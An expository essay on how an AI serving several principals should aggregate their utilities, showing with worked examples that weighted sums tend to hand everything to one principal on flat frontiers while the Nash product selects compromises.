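# Why an AI that maximizes a weighted sum of its principals' utilities tends to favor one of them, and which objectives produce compromise

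## One AI, several principals, and what counts as a compromise

An AI system that acts for several people at once needs a rule for trading off what they want. The most familiar rule multiplies each person's utility (a number for how well an outcome serves that person) by a fixed weight, adds up the results and picks the option with the highest total. In the simplest cases, this rule favors one person far more than the weights suggest, even when the weights are as close as 0.51 and 0.49.

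Take an AI that has to divide 100 dollars between Alice and Bob. Each cares only about their own share and values money linearly, so that the hundredth dollar is worth as much as the first. Count one dollar as one unit of utility for either of them. If Alice gets $x$ dollars, Bob gets $100 - x$, and with weights of 0.51 for Alice and 0.49 for Bob the total is

$$0.51x + 0.49(100 - x) = 49 + 0.02x.$$

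Every dollar that moves from Bob to Alice raises the total by 0.02, so the AI gives Alice all 100 dollars. That scores 51, while an even split scores 50 and giving Bob everything scores 49. If the weights were swapped, Bob would get all the money. A weight of 0.5001 has the same effect as one of 0.99. With equal weights, every split scores 50, so the AI is indifferent between them, including the two that leave one person with nothing. No choice of weights makes it prefer an even split, or a 60–40 split, to both of those extremes.

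### Who would share an AI

Alice and Bob are the AI's principals. *MPAC* (2026), a protocol for coordinating agents that answer to different parties, defines a principal as an entity that an agent acts for and is accountable to. A principal can be a user, a team, an organization, or an automated system with delegated authority. In that protocol's setting, each principal has its own agent, and nobody has the authority to settle a disagreement between Alice's agent and Bob's. If Alice and Bob share one AI, they still disagree, but the AI's objective has to determine in advance how the disagreement is resolved.

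Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, described two agents building a third, such as two nations that must decide whether to deploy an extremely powerful AI together, or a couple who buy a household robot and then give it conflicting commands. If the parties cannot agree on what the joint system should do, each can fall back on a system of its own. Between nations, Critch argued, that could mean an arms race in which neither side has enough time to make its system safe. Every party therefore has to find the shared AI attractive before it can be built. Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, added everyday examples, such as office software that a team controls jointly or a security system that several companies share.

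Both papers start from the weighted sum $w^1U^1 + w^2U^2$, which a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi supports, and both note that the parties could then bargain over the weights. They reject fixed weights because the principals may hold different beliefs about the world, in which case the weights should shift over time. The 100-dollar example raises a separate problem, which arises even if Alice and Bob agree on every fact. When they negotiate over weights, all that matters is whether Alice's weight is above or below one half, because whoever has the smaller weight gets none of the money.

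The weighted sum remains in use for AI agents with several principals. *Social Welfare under Heterogeneous Time Preferences* (2026) measures how well one agent serves all its principals by the unweighted sum of their discounted payoffs, and notes that rescaling the payoffs extends the method to any linear combination. Including only one principal in the objective does not remove the others' influence. *Multi-Agent AI as a Nested Principal-Agent Problem in Private Wealth Management* (2026) considers a system whose decisions affect both a client and the firm's manager. Even when the objective includes only the client, the manager's interests influence which alternatives the client sees and how much review a case receives.

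### What the numbers mean

Weights mean little until we know what the utilities measure. A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes so that a higher number goes with a more preferred outcome. The numbers give more than a ranking because they also represent preferences over lotteries, which are options that lead to one outcome or another with known probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives an example with three holiday destinations. Somebody prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam, and finds Bangkok exactly as good as a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1, Bangkok must be 3/4, which is the lottery's expected utility (the average of its prizes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities). If Amsterdam is 1 and Cardiff is 5, Bangkok is 4. Both scales describe the same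 preferences. John Nash's *The Bargaining Problem* (1950), the founding paper of modern bargaining theory, states the general rule that if $u$ represents a person's preferences, then so does $au + b$ for any positive $a$.

Each person's zero and unit are thus free choices, and nothing in Alice's and Bob's preferences makes a unit of hers equal to a unit of his. Two people can rank the three cities alike, down to the same lottery, while Cardiff delights one of them and merely disappoints the other least. For the 100 dollars this has an immediate consequence. Measure Bob's utility in half-dollars, which changes nothing about what he wants, and his term in the sum doubles:

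$$0.51x + 0.49 \cdot 2(100 - x) = 98 - 0.47x.$$

Now the AI gives everything to Bob, although the weights are still 0.51 and 0.49. The example depends on the extra assumption that each dollar gives one unit of utility.

### The diagram

We can plot the AI's options on a graph with Alice's utility on the horizontal axis and Bob's on the vertical axis. Each option is a point: (100, 0) if Alice gets the money, (0, 100) if Bob does, (50, 50) if they split it evenly, and (0, 0) if the AI hands out nothing. The options that distribute all the money lie on a straight line between the axes, and those that leave some undistributed fill the triangle beneath it. This triangle is the feasible set, which contains every combination of utilities the AI could bring about. Nash found the same shape, an isosceles right triangle, for any two bargainers who can pay each other and value money linearly.

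The sloping side of the triangle is the Pareto frontier, the set of feasible combinations in which no principal can gain without another losing. Economists call these combinations efficient. Here the frontier is a straight line because each extra dollar for Alice is a dollar less for Bob. An aggregator is the formula that turns the principals' utilities into the single number the AI maximizes. The weighted sum is one of many aggregators. The world and the principals' preferences determine which combinations are feasible, and the aggregator determines which of them the AI picks.

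Lotteries make the feasible set convex, meaning that it has no dents. If the AI can bring about two outcomes, it can also toss a coin between them, and the expected utilities of the toss lie halfway along the line that joins the two points. *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision* (Kıbrıs, 2008) gives the example of a couple who disagree about whether to spend Sunday in the park or at the movies and let a coin or the weather decide. The diagram shows only expected utilities, so a coin toss for the whole 100 dollars sits at the same point as the even split, (50, 50), even though the toss leaves one of the two with nothing.

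Frontiers can also bulge outward. Kıbrıs gives the example of the European Union negotiating with a candidate country over a tariff $t$ between 0 and 1, which the Union wants low and the candidate wants high. If the payoffs are $1 - t$ and $t$, the frontier is again a straight line. If they are $\sqrt{1-t}$ and $\sqrt{t}$, each side values each further gain less than the last, and so dislikes risk, and the frontier is a quarter circle. Alice and Bob's frontier would have the same shape if each valued money by its square root. The even split would then be worth about 7.07 to each of them and a coin toss for the whole sum only 5, so the toss would no longer lie on the frontier.

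### Ends, corners and compromises

Saying that the AI with weights of 0.51 and 0.49 "goes to an extreme" conflates several properties. They occur together in the 100-dollar example, but in other cases some can hold without the others.

A dictatorship point is the outcome one principal would choose if it alone controlled the AI. Alice's is (100, 0) and Bob's is (0, 100). Both are efficient, so a shared AI needs a standard beyond efficiency. Critch made the same point about his own results, noting that a policy that maximizes the first player's utility with no regard for the second is Pareto optimal, yet nobody would expect two nations to agree to it.

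A corner solution is an optimum in which some principal gains nothing although an efficient outcome exists in which everyone gains. Gains are measured from a zero point, which Nash sets at the utility each party can expect without cooperation and Kıbrıs calls the disagreement point. For Alice and Bob, it has so far been no money. If Bob could get 20 dollars without cooperating, a share of 15 would be no gain to him, and an AI that chose it would have reached a corner solution even though Bob received money.

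With three principals, a corner solution need not be anyone's dictatorship point. Suppose Carol joins Alice and Bob and values money as they do, and the weights are 0.4 for Alice, 0.4 for Bob and 0.2 for Carol. The AI is then indifferent between all the ways of dividing the 100 dollars between Alice and Bob, and it may well divide them evenly, but Carol gets nothing in any of them.

A compromise outcome is an efficient outcome in which every principal gains something but none gets its dictatorship point, so each also gives something up. The definition leaves open how much each principal should get. Even a division of 99 dollars to 1 can qualify, so a fair division requires more than compromise in this sense.

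*Multi-Agent AI as a Nested Principal-Agent Problem in Private Wealth Management* gives an example in which the AI reaches a dictatorship point without a corner solution. The AI has three options, with values for the client and the manager of (1, 1/4), (1/4, 1) and (3/5, 3/5). If each would get zero with no deal, the client's favorite still gives the manager a gain of 1/4, so it is a dictatorship point but not a corner solution. The third option is the only compromise, but no weights select it, because it scores 3/5 at any weights that add up to one, while the better of the other two always scores at least 5/8.

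That changes if the AI may toss a coin. A fair toss between the client's favorite and the manager's favorite gives each of them an expected utility of 5/8, more than the 3/5 each gets from the third option. The third option is then no longer efficient, and the toss replaces it as a compromise. The weighted sum still does not favor the toss. With equal weights, the AI is indifferent between the toss and either favorite, and with any other weights it takes one of the favorites.

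An extreme point is a feasible combination that is not a mixture of two others. The triangle for the 100 dollars has three extreme points: the two dictatorship points and the origin, where nobody gets anything. The even split is not extreme, because it lies midway between the two dictatorship points. On the quarter circle, every point of the frontier is extreme, including the one where Alice and Bob do equally well, because any mixture of two points on the curve falls inside it. An AI that picks an extreme point therefore does not necessarily favor one party.

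A feasible set with straight edges can also have a compromise at an extreme point. In an example from Critch and Russell, Alice and Bob share a cake, and each has a utility of 0 for no cake, 20 for half and 30 for all of it. (Their argument depends on a disagreement about the cake's color, which is ignored here.) A coin toss for the whole cake gives each an expected utility of only 15, and no other mixture of the remaining options gives both of them 20. The half-and-half split is therefore both an extreme point and a compromise. Critch and Russell show that an AI maximizing a weighted sum chooses it whenever Alice's weight is between 1/3 and 2/3. At a weight of 0.51, the AI therefore splits the cake evenly, whereas in the money example it gave everything to one principal.

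Whether a weighted sum yields a compromise thus depends on the shape of the frontier, which the principals may not know when they choose an objective. Critch listed a version of this as an open problem for his approach. When the frontier has a flat stretch, weights can direct the machine to that stretch but can't determine which point on it the machine chooses. He suggested slightly modifying the players' utility functions so that the frontier curves, which would sacrifice only a tiny amount of utility. Another possibility is to keep the utilities and change how they are combined. Which objectives, then, lead a single AI to a compromise, and how much utility must some principal forgo, or how far must the AI depart from the usual rules for choosing under risk, to reach it?

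## Why a weighted sum goes to one end of the frontier

### The last point of contact

On the diagram of the 100 dollars, mark every point at which the weighted sum equals 50. With weights of 0.51 for Alice and 0.49 for Bob, these points satisfy

$$0.51u_A + 0.49u_B = 50,$$

which is the equation of a straight line. A total of 51 gives a parallel line slightly farther from the origin. All these lines fall at a rate of 0.51/0.49, or about 1.04, so one more unit for Alice makes up for 1.04 fewer for Bob. The rate is the same whether Bob has 90 units or almost none, since it depends only on the ratio of the weights.

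Moving the line outward without changing its slope increases the weighted sum. The sum is largest when any further move would take the line off the feasible set, and the optimum is wherever the line still touches the set. The course notes *LP Formulation and Geometry* use the same picture for any number of dimensions, with a plane instead of a line in three.

The money frontier falls at a rate of 1, slightly less steeply than the lines of equal weighted total. The line for a total of 49.5 crosses it where Alice gets 25 dollars, and the line for 50 crosses it where she gets 50. The line for 51 touches the feasible set only at (100, 0), where Alice has everything. If the lines were slightly shallower than the frontier, the crossing point would move the other way as the total rose, ending at (0, 100).

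On a curved frontier, the optimum can lie between the ends. If Alice and Bob value money by its square root, the frontier is a quarter circle, nearly level at Bob's end and nearly vertical at Alice's. The sliding line just touches the curve where the curve falls at a rate of 1.04, which gives Alice 52 dollars and Bob 48. *Novel insights into Pareto fronts in multiobjective topology optimization* (2026), a study of structural design, describes the weighted sum as a way of indexing the frontier by its slope. Each ratio of weights corresponds to a slope, and the optimum is where the frontier has that slope. Evenly spaced weights therefore give points that bunch together where the frontier bends most.

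A flat stretch of the frontier has one slope, so a single ratio of weights makes every point on it optimal, and no other ratio makes any interior point optimal. At a kink, a range of ratios makes the same point optimal. The even split of the cake in Critch and Russell's example is a kink, because the frontier falls at a rate of 1/2 on one side of it and 2 on the other.

### What linear programming guarantees

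The general result behind this picture is the fundamental theorem of linear programming. Linear programming studies how to maximize or minimize a linear function, such as a weighted sum, over a region with flat sides, called a polyhedron. The theorem, as stated in *LP Formulation and Geometry*, is that if the polyhedron has an extreme point and the problem has an optimal solution, then some extreme point is optimal. The *Week 2 Lecture Notes* from an MIT optimization course identify the qualifying polyhedra as exactly those that are nonempty and contain no line running to infinity in both directions. For every linear objective over such a polyhedron, either the objective can improve without limit or some extreme point is optimal. A bounded set of utilities never contains a line of this kind.

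The proof starts with the set of all optimal points, which is a smaller polyhedron with an extreme point of its own. If this point were a mixture of two other feasible points, its total would be an average of their totals. Since neither total can exceed the maximum, both would have to equal it, so both points would be optimal too. The extreme point would then be a mixture of two other optimal points, which contradicts its being an extreme point of the optimal set.

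The theorem guarantees only that at least one optimum is an extreme point. When the line of equal total runs parallel to a side, every point of that side is optimal. An extreme point also doesn't have to favor anybody, as the cake example shows. *LP Formulation and Geometry* points out that every boundary point of a disk is extreme, so on a disk the theorem does almost nothing to locate the optimum.

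A polyhedron, however, has only finitely many extreme points. Whatever weights Alice and Bob choose, the AI picks one of these points unless there is a tie, and the frontier of the 100 dollars has only two.

The same geometry applies to an AI that makes many decisions in sequence. The usual model is a Markov decision process, in which the AI moves between states, picks an action in each and collects a separate reward for each principal. *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?* (2024) proves that the long-term rewards available to the AI form a polyhedron whose corners come from policies that never randomize. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) notes that a linear objective has an optimum at a corner, while a nonlinear one may have its optimum inside a face. To reach a point inside a face, the AI may have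 to randomize in as many states as there are objectives.

### One hat, two principals

Would it help to let the AI toss a coin? Suppose it has a single hat to give away. Having the hat is worth 1 to Alice and 1 to Bob, and going without is worth 0. The AI can hand it over outright, or it can run a lottery in which Alice wins with probability $p$. The expected utilities are then $p$ and $1-p$, and the weighted sum is

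$$0.51p + 0.49(1-p) = 0.49 + 0.02p.$$

This has the same form as the total for the 100 dollars, with a probability in place of an amount of money, and the AI sets $p$ to 1. It prefers to give the hat to Alice whenever her weight is above one half, and to Bob whenever her weight is below one half. At exactly one half, it is indifferent between all lotteries, including the two that are certain to give the hat to a particular person.

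Whatever the weights, a lottery such as a coin toss can match the weighted sum of its best outcome but can't exceed it. The lottery's weighted sum is the average of its outcomes' weighted sums, and an average is never larger than the largest number in it.

Lotteries do change the shape of the feasible set. Without them, the frontier may bend inward. The essay *Total utilitarianism is fine*, which defends the weighted sum, concedes that no weighted sum is maximized in such a dip, because the sliding line passes the dip while still touching the frontier elsewhere. *Comparing Scalar Objective Functions for Multi-Criteria Engineering Optimization* (2026) found that, as the weights varied on an inward-bending frontier, the weighted sum switched between the two endpoints, while three other ways of combining the criteria reached points in between.

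Lotteries between the outcomes on either side of the dip replace it with a straight line of compromises. This is one reason that Che, Kim and colleagues (2020) call convexity a mild assumption in *Characterizing Pareto Optima*. But because the line is straight, the AI never strictly prefers a compromise on it to both ends.

### A small change in weight, a large change in outcome

On a flat frontier, the outcome changes discontinuously with the weights. In the 100-dollar example, it jumps from one end to the other as Alice's weight passes one half. *Trade-off invariance for weighted scalarizations in multi-objective optimization* (2026) examines a similar straight frontier and finds that the points between the ends maximize the weighted sum only when the weight is exactly 1/2, where they all tie. The AI then needs a tie-breaking rule to determine the split.

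A small change in the trade-off has the same effect as a small change in the weights. If the weights stay at 0.51 and 0.49 but Bob's bank adds a 5 percent bonus to whatever he receives, giving him all the money produces a total of $0.49 \times 105 = 51.45$. This is more than the 51 from giving it all to Alice, so the AI switches from giving her everything to giving him everything. The switch happens at a bonus of just over 4 percent.

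Nobody can observe utilities directly, so the AI has to estimate them, and a small error can also send all the money to one person. If the AI overestimates what a dollar is worth to Bob by 5 percent, it will give him everything. Where the frontier curves strongly, an error of that size would shift a dollar or two.

### Where flat frontiers come from

Money is the most common source of flat frontiers. *Principal-Agent Problem with Third Party* (Lin and Zhang, 2024) models a party that pays a worker to carry out an action. The action brings the payer an expected reward $r$ and costs the worker $c$. If the payment is $s$ and neither side minds risk, the payer ends up with $r - s$ and the worker with $s - c$. These always add up to $r - c$, so varying the payment traces a straight line with a slope of −1. Maximizing an equal-weight sum selects the action with the largest surplus $r - c$, but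 the payment doesn't affect the sum. If the weights differ, maximizing the sum pushes the payment to whatever limit the situation allows. If the worker is averse to risk, the line becomes a curve.

Conflicts over resources can have the same structure. *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay by the research organization Forethought on how groups with different moral views might share the long-run future, considers views on which twice the resources produce twice the value. It argues that two groups with such views usually have little to gain from a deal unless some hybrid use of the resources serves both views well. Without such a use, the frontier between the two groups is close to a straight line.

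### How diminishing returns restore compromise

Suppose that Alice and Bob each value $x$ dollars at $x^a$, where $a$ lies between 0 and 1. The closer $a$ is to 1, the more slowly the value of an extra dollar falls. If Alice's weight is $w$ and she gets $x$ dollars, the total is

$$w\,x^a + (1-w)(100-x)^a.$$

Moving a dollar from Bob to Alice adds about $w\,a\,x^{a-1}$ to this total and takes away about $(1-w)\,a\,(100-x)^{a-1}$. At the optimum the two are equal, which gives

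$$\frac{x}{100-x} = \left(\frac{w}{1-w}\right)^{1/(1-a)}.$$

The AI thus divides the money in proportion to the weights raised to a power, which grows without limit as $a$ approaches 1. With logarithmic utility the power is 1, so the shares equal the weights.

| Value of $x$ dollars | Power | Alice's share at weight 0.55 | Alice's share at weight 0.51 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\log x$ | 1 | 55% | 51% |
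| $x^{0.5}$ | 2 | 60% | 52% |
| $x^{0.75}$ | 4 | 69% | 54% |
| $x^{0.9}$ | 10 | 88% | 60% |
| $x^{0.99}$ | 100 | almost 100% | 98% |
| $x$ | none | 100% | 100% |

Strictly speaking, every row but the last is a compromise. With these utilities, the first fraction of a dollar adds so much utility per dollar that the AI never leaves anyone with nothing. In practice, though, one person's share may be too small to matter. At $a = 0.99$ and a weight of 0.55 for Alice, Bob's share is about a fifty-thousandth of a cent. The jump also becomes a very steep slope. At the same $a$, raising Alice's weight from 0.49 to 0.51 increases her share from 2 percent to 98 percent.

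*Total utilitarianism is fine* dismisses the complaint about linear trade-offs, arguing that real people have diminishing returns and that the example therefore tests our intuitions on a case that doesn't occur. But Bob gets a share only if returns diminish enough over the amount at stake to offset the difference in weights. Suppose both have logarithmic utility and each already owns 10,000 dollars. The first extra dollar is worth 1/10,000 to Bob, and the last of the 100 is worth 1/10,100 to Alice. These values differ by 1 percent, while the weights of 0.51 and 0.49 differ by 4 percent, so the AI still gives Alice everything. If 10,000 dollars were at stake instead, Alice would get 5,300 and Bob 4,700.

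The effect eventually stops building up. If the AI repeatedly divides 100 dollars between Alice and Bob, and both keep what they receive, Bob starts to get a share once Alice has about 4 percent more than he does.

The problem can return when the stakes are very large. According to Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026), people who have become extremely rich satisfy their ordinary wants first, then spend most of their remaining wealth on any desires that grow in proportion to resources, such as wanting more simulated copies of oneself. It is uncertain whether future people will have such desires. If they do, the resources left after everyone's ordinary wants are satisfied have constant returns, and the frontier for dividing them can be flat.

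### Compromise without diminishing returns

A weighted sum can also produce a compromise without diminishing returns. Suppose the AI must settle two yes-or-no questions on which Alice and Bob want opposite answers. Winning the first is worth 9 to Alice and 1 to Bob, and winning the second is worth 1 to Alice and 9 to Bob. There are four possible results.

| Who wins | Alice's utility | Bob's utility | Weighted sum |
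|---|---|---|---|
| Alice wins both | 10 | 0 | $10w$ |
| Alice wins the first, Bob the second | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Bob wins the first, Alice the second | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bob wins both | 0 | 10 | $10(1-w)$ |

The result (9, 9) has the highest weighted sum whenever Alice's weight $w$ is between 0.1 and 0.9. Maximizing the sum amounts to deciding each question separately. Alice wins the first question if $9w$ is greater than $1-w$, which is true when her weight is above 0.1. She wins the second only if $w$ is greater than $9(1-w)$, which requires a weight above 0.9.

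The compromise arises only because the two people care more about different questions. If each values the more important question at 6 and the other at 4, the exchange maximizes the sum only for weights between 0.4 and 0.6. If the values are 5.2 and 4.8, the range shrinks to 0.48–0.52. If both people value each question at 5, the possible results are (10, 0), (5, 5) and (0, 10), which lie on a straight line, and with unequal weights the person with the larger weight wins both questions.

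With more questions, the frontier gains more corners and the jumps become smaller. Suppose nine questions are worth 1, 2, ..., 9 to Alice and 9, 8, ..., 1 to Bob. When Alice's weight is 0.51, she wins the five questions that matter most to her, scoring 35 to Bob's 30. At 0.49, only the middle question goes to Bob instead, so she scores 30 and he scores 35. If all nine questions were worth 5 to both, the same change in weight would move the result from (45, 0) to (0, 45).

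Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* lists differences that could let moral groups trade, and the same differences can bend the frontier. Groups may value different natural resources or places, differ in how much they care about the present compared with the future, or have different attitudes to risk. In one example, a group with common-sense values gets the Milky Way, a utilitarian group gets all the other reachable galaxies, and both come close to the best future they can imagine. An AI that maximizes a weighted sum could well choose that division for a wide range of weights.

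Groups that resemble each other can be harder to reconcile than groups that differ. Forethought describes two people who both care about worship but want to worship different deities. Each has more to gain from a deal with an environmentalist than with the other worshipper, since no act of worship serves both deities. The two worshippers correspond to the case in the two-question example where everything is worth 5 to both sides.

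### Goods that everybody values

Maximizing a weighted sum also produces compromise when the principals all value some shared good, and its total value to them is greater than that of the goods only one of them values. *Moral public goods are a big deal* describes a million people who each own a galaxy. They can spend their resources on copies of themselves, which nobody else values, or on a shared good, such as flourishing civilizations, which everyone values. Each person values the private good a thousand times as much as the shared one, and the value of each good is linear in the resources spent on it.

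If everyone spends on themselves, each gets a utility of 1. If everyone spends on the shared good, each gets 0.001 from each of the million galaxies, for a utility of 1,000. Forethought presents this as an argument for trade, but worries that people would try to enjoy the shared good without contributing to it. A single AI in charge of all the resources would not have this problem, and maximizing the unweighted sum of utilities would lead it to the same allocation, because a galaxy spent on one person's copies adds 1 to the sum, while a galaxy spent on the shared good adds $1{,}000{,}000 \times 0.001 = 1{,}000$.

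The AI can still choose the shared good when the weights are unequal. If the weights add up to 1, a galaxy spent on the shared good adds 0.001 to the weighted sum however the weights are distributed, and a galaxy spent on one person's copies adds that person's weight. The AI switches away from the shared good only if someone's weight exceeds 0.001, which is a thousand times the equal share. In the 100-dollar example, a weight slightly above the equal share was enough to make the AI favor one person.

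Forethought's second example adds diminishing returns. Ten billion people share 100 trillion dollars, and each values ordinary comforts at the square root of the dollars spent on them. Each person also gets 0.025 units of utility from a dollar spent on copies of themselves, and $5 \times 10^{-12}$ from a dollar spent on the shared good, whoever spends it. A single person who controlled all the money would spend 400 dollars on comforts and the rest on copies. If everyone coordinates, they spend 1 trillion dollars on comforts, or 100 dollars per person, and the other 99 trillion on the shared good. An equal-weight AI would choose the same split, because a dollar spent on the shared good adds 0.05 to the total utility of ten billion people, twice as much as a dollar spent on copies. With fewer than 5 billion people, it would spend nothing on the shared good.

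Everyone has to share the good, not just many people. Forethought mentions nationalists who value a benefit to their nation 100 times as much as one to the whole world, so they would rather cooperate with a billion compatriots than with ten billion people. If the world consisted of ten such nations of equal size, a unit of resources spent on one nation would add ten times as much to an equal-weight sum as a unit spent on the world. The sum would be the same whichever nation the AI favored. If the members of one nation had a slightly higher weight, the AI would spend everything on that nation and leave nine billion people with nothing, although the worldwide good would have benefited everyone.

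### The exact conditions for a corner solution

For two principals, the conditions depend on the frontier's steepness at two places, measured as the units Bob loses for each unit Alice gains. We assume that the AI can use lotteries, so the frontier is straight or bulges outward, and that some efficient outcome gives both principals a gain. Let $s_A$ be the steepness just before Bob's gain reaches zero, moving toward Alice's end of the frontier, and let $s_B$ be the steepness just before Alice's gain reaches zero, moving toward Bob's end. Because of the frontier's shape, $s_A$ is at least as large as $s_B$.

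An outcome that gives Bob no gain is then optimal exactly when

$$\frac{w}{1-w} \ge s_A,$$

and an outcome that gives Alice no gain is optimal exactly when $w/(1-w) \le s_B$. For ratios strictly between $s_B$ and $s_A$, both gain at every optimum.

| Case | $s_B$ | $s_A$ | Weights on Alice at which both always gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 dollars, linear utility | 1 | 1 | none |
| 100 dollars, logarithmic utility, 10,000 dollars each already | 0.990 | 1.010 | 0.498 to 0.502 |
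| The cake | 1/2 | 2 | 1/3 to 2/3 |
| Two questions worth 9 and 1 | 1/9 | 9 | 0.1 to 0.9 |
| 100 dollars, square-root utility | 0 | infinite | every weight between 0 and 1 |

A corner solution is optimal at every choice of weights only if $s_A$ and $s_B$ are equal, which means the frontier is flat all the way between these two points. A short flat stretch in the middle of a curved frontier still makes the optimum jump as the weights change, but only from one compromise to another.

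These conditions depend on the zero point, but the AI's choice doesn't. Subtracting a constant from Bob's utility lowers the total of every option equally, so the ranking stays the same. If Bob could get 20 dollars without cooperating, the AI with weights of 0.51 for Alice and 0.49 for Bob would still give all 100 dollars to Alice, and Bob would end up 20 dollars worse off than if he had never agreed to share the AI.

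With more principals, the condition is simplest when they divide one resource, each cares only about their own share, and each additional amount is worth no more to them than the one before. A principal then gets nothing at an optimum exactly when a first small amount for them would add no more to the weighted sum than the last small amount adds for anyone who receives some. Suppose Alice, Bob and Carol have weights of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. If they all value money linearly, Carol gets nothing, because a dollar for her adds only 0.2 while a dollar for either of the others adds 0.4. If each person's utility were instead the square root of the money they received, she would get one ninth of the money.

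## The Nash product and why it selects a compromise

Maximizing the weighted sum gave Carol a ninth of the money if everyone's utility was the square root of the money they received, and nothing if it was linear. Maximizing the Nash product gives her a fifth in both cases, because it multiplies the principals' gains instead of adding their utilities.

Alice's gain is $u_A - d_A$, her utility minus her zero point, and Bob's is $u_B - d_B$. With weights $w_A$ and $w_B$, the AI maximizes

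$$(u_A - d_A)^{w_A}\,(u_B - d_B)^{w_B}$$

over the feasible combinations that leave neither of them below the zero point. With equal weights, this amounts to maximizing the plain product of the two gains. Each further principal adds one more factor. Since a larger number always has a larger logarithm, the AI can equally well maximize

$$w_A\log(u_A - d_A) + w_B\log(u_B - d_B).$$

Maximizing the Nash product also means maximizing a weighted sum, but of the logarithms of the principals' gains. Many other functions could replace the logarithm.

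Suppose Alice and Bob are dividing 100 dollars, value money linearly and get nothing without an agreement. With equal weights, the AI maximizes $x(100-x)$, where $x$ is Alice's share in dollars. This product is 0 if one person gets everything, 900 for a 90–10 split, 2,400 for 60–40 and 2,500 for 50–50. With weights of 0.51 and 0.49, the best split is 51–49, and with weights of 0.9 and 0.1 it is 90–10. Each hundredth of weight is worth a dollar, so Alice and Bob now have something to gain by bargaining over the weights.

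The product also leads to a compromise over the single hat if the AI applies it to expected utilities. The AI then holds a lottery that Alice wins with probability 0.51. It strictly prefers this lottery to giving the hat to either person outright, whereas an expected-utility maximizer never strictly prefers a lottery to all of its possible outcomes.

### What one more unit counts for

For a principal with weight $w_i$ and gain $g_i$, a small increase in gain raises the sum of logarithms by $w_i/g_i$ per unit, so the same increase adds more when the principal has gained less.

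| Division (Alice–Bob) | One more dollar for Alice | One more dollar for Bob |
|---|---|---|
| 99–1 | 0.005 | 0.490 |
| 75–25 | 0.007 | 0.020 |
| 51–49 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 25–75 | 0.020 | 0.007 |
| 1–99 | 0.510 | 0.005 |

At 99–1, a dollar for Bob counts about 95 times as much as a dollar for Alice, so the AI moves money to him until the split reaches 51–49, where a dollar counts the same for both. As Bob's gain approaches zero, the value of his next dollar grows without limit, so no finite advantage in Alice's weight can offset it.

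With equal weights, the AI makes a small trade if it raises one person's gain by a larger percentage than it lowers the other's. Rachmilevitch, in *The Nash bargaining solution* (2023), writes the condition for the optimum as an equality between the two people's ratios of marginal utility (the utility of the next small amount) to utility. Suppose Alice's utility is proportional to the money she receives and Bob's is proportional to the square root of his. At an even split of 100 dollars, another dollar would raise her utility by 2 percent but his by only 1 percent. The AI therefore gives her more, until she has 66.67 dollars and another dollar would raise either person's utility by 1.5 percent. Bob ends up with less money because his returns diminish faster, and he would get more if he could persuade the AI that his returns diminish no faster than hers.

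In Nash's example, Bill and Jack barter nine objects. Bill gets Jack's pen, toy and knife in exchange for a book, a whip, a ball and a bat, for a gain of 12 to Bill and 5 to Jack. The ball is worth 2 to Bill and only 1 to Jack, so an AI that maximized the unweighted sum of their gains would leave it with Bill. The gains would then be 14 and 4, which raises the sum from 17 to 18 but lowers the product from 60 to 56. The product is higher when Jack gets the ball because this raises his gain by a quarter and lowers Bill's by only a seventh.

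If every weight is positive and some available outcome benefits everyone, the AI never chooses a corner solution that leaves a principal with no gain. Such a solution has a product of zero, so any outcome that benefits everyone scores higher. The optimum is also efficient, because raising one principal's gain without lowering another's would increase the product.

But the AI can still choose a dictatorship point. If the only options are (10, 8), (7, 10) and lotteries between them, the equal-weight product is highest at (10, 8), which is Alice's favorite. Bob is hardly neglected here, since he gets four fifths of his maximum. The more serious limitation is that a positive gain may be tiny, as when Bob has a weight of 0.001 and gets ten cents.

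### Nash's axioms

Nash did not start from the formula. He considered two rational people with equal bargaining skill and full knowledge of each other's tastes, and listed conditions that a reasonable agreement between them should satisfy:

- The agreement is efficient.
- If swapping the two people leaves the feasible set unchanged, they gain equally.
- Measuring somebody's utility in different units does not change the agreement. Nash built this condition into his set-up.
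- Removing options that the two people would not have chosen anyway does not change the agreement. Economists call this independence of irrelevant alternatives.

Nash proved that only the equal-weight product satisfies all of them. The cake, where the best outcomes are (30, 0), (20, 20) and (0, 30), illustrates the proof. The first step is to rescale the utilities so that the outcome with the highest product becomes (1, 1). Dividing them all by 20 does this and turns the other two outcomes into (1.5, 0) and (0, 1.5). No feasible outcome can now have a total above 2. If one did, a lottery between it and (1, 1) that gave it a small enough probability would have a product above 1, but 1 is the maximum.

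The feasible set therefore fits inside a larger, symmetric region bounded by the line where the two utilities sum to 2. If every option in that region were available, symmetry and efficiency would require (1, 1). Going back to the feasible set removes only options the two people would not have chosen, so they still agree on (1, 1).

Weights of 0.51 and 0.49 violate the symmetry condition because they produce a 51–49 split even when the two people's positions are identical. The weighted product still satisfies the other three conditions.

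Critics dispute independence of irrelevant alternatives more than any other condition. Nash argued that two people who would accept a bargain from a long list should also be willing to agree beforehand to ignore the rest of the list. But suppose a legal limit prevents Alice from receiving more than 50 of the 100 dollars. The even split is still available, so the AI still chooses it, although Alice now gets the most she could have and Bob gets only half of his maximum.

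Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, proposed different axioms that also lead to a unique solution, in which each person receives the same fraction of their largest possible gain. With the limit in place, Alice gets 33.33 dollars and Bob gets 66.67, two thirds of the maximum for each. Whether this is an improvement depends on why the limit exists. If it reflects how much Alice could benefit, counting it seems reasonable. If it is a bank's transfer limit, it is hard to see why Alice should lose about 17 dollars over a payment she was never going to receive. Both solutions avoid corners, and without the limit they divide the money evenly.

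### A single optimum that moves smoothly

If the AI can use lotteries and every weight is positive, exactly one combination of utilities maximizes the product. If two different combinations tied for the highest product, a coin toss between them would give each principal the average of the two gains, and this would produce a higher product than either. For example, divisions of 60–40 and 40–60 both have a product of 2,400, while a coin toss between them has a product of 2,500.

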